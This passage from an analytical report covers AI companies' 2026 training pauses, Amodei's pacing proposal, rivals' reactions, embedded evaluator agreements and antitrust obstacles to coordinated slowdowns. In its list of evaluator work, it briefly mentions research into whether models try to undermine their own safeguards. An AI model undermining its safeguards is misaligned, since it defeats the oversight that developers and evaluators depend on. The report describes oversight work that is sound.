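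The delay is real restraint if Anthropic's account is accurate, though it probably sets the company back by less than six weeks. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the lost time. It also reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to security, safeguards and related work, and that more than 100 other employees will follow. Those transfers could slow Anthropic's capability research for longer than the delay lasts. Amodei said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

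As far as the reports from early December show, OpenAI did not respond by announcing a similar delay, and it supported restraint only under certain conditions. A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman published their own, which proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a statement by Altman that these limits would rise "as confidence in safety measures increases". According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI also asked for common standards so that companies which take more time over safety do not fall behind faster competitors, and said that its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

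The prospectus had been public for five weeks by the time the essay appeared, so OpenAI had more warning than the few days in December one would assume from the headlines. A few days would have been too short for OpenAI to change its training plans.

### What Amodei proposed

In his September essay, Amodei tried to turn separate pauses into a plan that rivals could join. By "pacing" he meant continuing to train models but taking enough time to make them safe and to let outside evaluators confirm it. He wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous one might behave. Researchers can learn much from current models, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

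Amodei began with embedded evaluators, who would have lasting, employee-like access to a company's systems and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. According to *The problem with slowing down AI*, an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel, Amodei ranked possible agreements from easiest to hardest, starting with a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, followed by joint testing before release, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a full pause.

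Anthropic committed itself only to letting the evaluators in. They may delay a project if they find a problem, but otherwise a company can keep its schedule. Limits on speed would hurt a company much more if it adopted them alone, and Amodei left those to agreement between companies and governments.

Even an agreement among all the developers in democracies would allow only a limited slowdown. Berkowitz quotes Amodei's warning that if they slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". ChinaTalk estimates that lead at six or seven months, which is less than the year or two Amodei hopes to gain, though it would last somewhat longer if Chinese developers had less to copy.

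### What rivals endorsed

Amodei published at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 12 September. Musk replied "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

They agreed to less than the headlines implied. Altman promised that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-like access. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that Musk's three words did not commit xAI to any policy. He later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities in this way would slow releases without reducing the danger from internal use.

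Altman went further than Musk on speed, writing that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be". He added that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. If so, the essay may have influenced the timing of his statement more than his views. OpenAI's own incident had already given the company reason to discuss pacing.

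In an interview published the same day, Altman said OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. This was also a form of restraint, since a listing would have exposed OpenAI to more pressure from investors. Anthropic did not match it, listing on 19 November and raising $81.3 billion, according to UA.News.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, the calls for a slowdown were an election-season trick or a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Anthropic's delay partly meets his challenge.

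Anthropic has set itself a 14-day waiting period, but Tech Trenches reports that it wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. The proposed wait is four to six times as long, which suggests roughly how much more a developer will accept if its rivals have to do the same. The ratio is only a rough guide because Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment, and a company may ask lawmakers for more than it expects to get. Still, it is consistent with Gan's comparison of racing with a common rule.

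### Whether companies kept the evaluator pledge

Anthropic began to carry out its pledge on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish their findings without prior approval, and Anthropic can ask them to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture.

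METR is the only organisation with this much access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers, the lowest of which includes SecureBio, a biosafety organisation that does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

OpenAI followed on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Their work is more limited in time and scope:

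- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own safeguards, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests of alignment, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
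- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report, also includes OpenAI's reply that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that the company expects to deepen the arrangements. Apollo Research did at least secure the right to explain publicly what it could not examine.

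The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (called thezvi earlier in this report) welcomed the choice of organisations in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but concluded that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. In a December post, he wrote that neither company gives the full access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

This is the closest any rival came to matching Anthropic in 2026. OpenAI acted on the same safety practice and knew about Anthropic's commitment, and Altman referred to the idea when he adopted it. The cause is less clear than it was in September, because by November governments were also putting pressure on OpenAI. The company linked the programme to its commitments under a White House accord and, as Mowshowitz noticed, did not mention Altman's pledge. California sued OpenAI in the same week, alleging that its culture put growth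 and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Developers that match each other's use of evaluators could later find it easier to match each other's speed as well, if the evaluators also confirmed when training runs stopped and started. OpenAI's agreements do not yet seem to provide for this, since they focus on alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

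### Antitrust law and the charge of protecting incumbents

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, so two AI companies would take a legal risk if they promised each other to pause, though either could pause alone. Amodei acknowledged this when he wrote that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

The law also makes matching harder to recognise. If a company said publicly that it had slowed down because its rival had, a lawyer could use the statement to argue that the two had an understanding. Developers therefore have a reason to present every pause as their own decision. None of them credits a rival, but this is weak evidence that rivals had no influence.

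Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objects to giving the leading companies a waiver. He wrote that under Amodei's plan, "a handful of the most powerful labs based in one country" would decide how fast the technology should advance. An agreement to slow down could protect the leading companies' position by stopping smaller rivals from catching up and by adding evaluator and compliance costs that would weigh more heavily on small companies. Amodei himself argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

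Gomez has a commercial interest, but his objection is a good one to a rule that slows every company by the same proportion, because such a rule would preserve their current ranking. The objection is weaker against unilateral restraint, since a leader that slows down alone gives its rivals a chance to catch up. A common rule could also give them that chance by binding only the companies at the frontier. The pacing strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* likewise lets the follower catch up, and Anthropic's waiting period is similar in that it applies only to models that advance the frontier.

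Such a rule would answer the charge of protecting incumbents, but it would give the leaders less reason to sign because they would have to accept more competitors at the frontier. In Gan's baseline, each additional competitor makes the others go faster.

### Washington and Beijing

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these measures limits how fast the companies work. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution had already warned that outside audits would remain "company-controlled" until the companies' promises were settled and public, according to The Times of Israel.

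The accord helped spread the part of Amodei's plan that slows companies the least. The government was much less willing to support the rest. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Without official support, developers cannot get the legal protection they would need to agree on limits.

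China's reaction was also hostile. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude the country from global governance. Chinese officials had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and stop its companies from copying American models. A government that sees restraint as a trick, as Sakharov expected Stalin to, is unlikely to match a pause by American companies.

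The two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. The channel could help each side learn about the other's accidents, but a company's decision to pause might never be reported through it because a pause is not an accident.

### Why a pause of weeks says little about a pause of a year

None of the training pauses in 2026 clearly led a rival to pause its own training. This is not strong evidence against the action-reaction account, because in most cases rivals had not had time to respond.

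Richardson's equation gives a sense of the problem. In the reactive world, where k = 0.8 and g = 1, a developer whose only rival stops completely wants to slow from a speed of 5 to 1. But it has running projects, staff and customers, so suppose it closes only a fifth of the remaining gap every six weeks. (That rate is an invention for illustration.)

| Length of the rival's pause | Speed at the end if the developer reacts strongly | Speed at the end if internal drivers set its pace |
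|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 4.8 | 5 |
| Six weeks | 4.2 | 5 |
| One year | 1.6 | 5 |

After 11 days, the two accounts differ by only about 5 percent, even if the developer hears of the pause immediately. Outsiders would also struggle to see a difference after six weeks. If a speed of 5 corresponds to 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the reacting developer would lose about 0.1 points over the six weeks, far too little to stand out from the usual scatter around the trend line. Over a year, it would lose about 6 points, which should be visible.

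A longer pause would also change rivals' incentives. Developers usually go more than six weeks between releases, so a rival can ignore a six-week pause and end up in nearly the same position. If a leader stopped for a year, most of its competitors would overtake it, and each would have to decide whether it still needed to hurry. In Gan's model, these competitors would slow down only partly.

A longer pause would also put more pressure on the company that paused. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent on the morning its six-week delay made headlines, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day for another reason. Investors who tolerate six weeks without a new model might not tolerate a year, and customers could leave. Rivals know this, so they might keep to their own plans and wait for the pause to end early.

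There are reasons to expect a long pause to be more likely than a short one to slow rivals. Followers would run out of new methods to copy, and evaluators would have time to confirm that the leader had stopped. Over a year, rivals would also have to decide whether to order their next data centres. They had no need to reconsider those orders for a pause of 11 days or six weeks.
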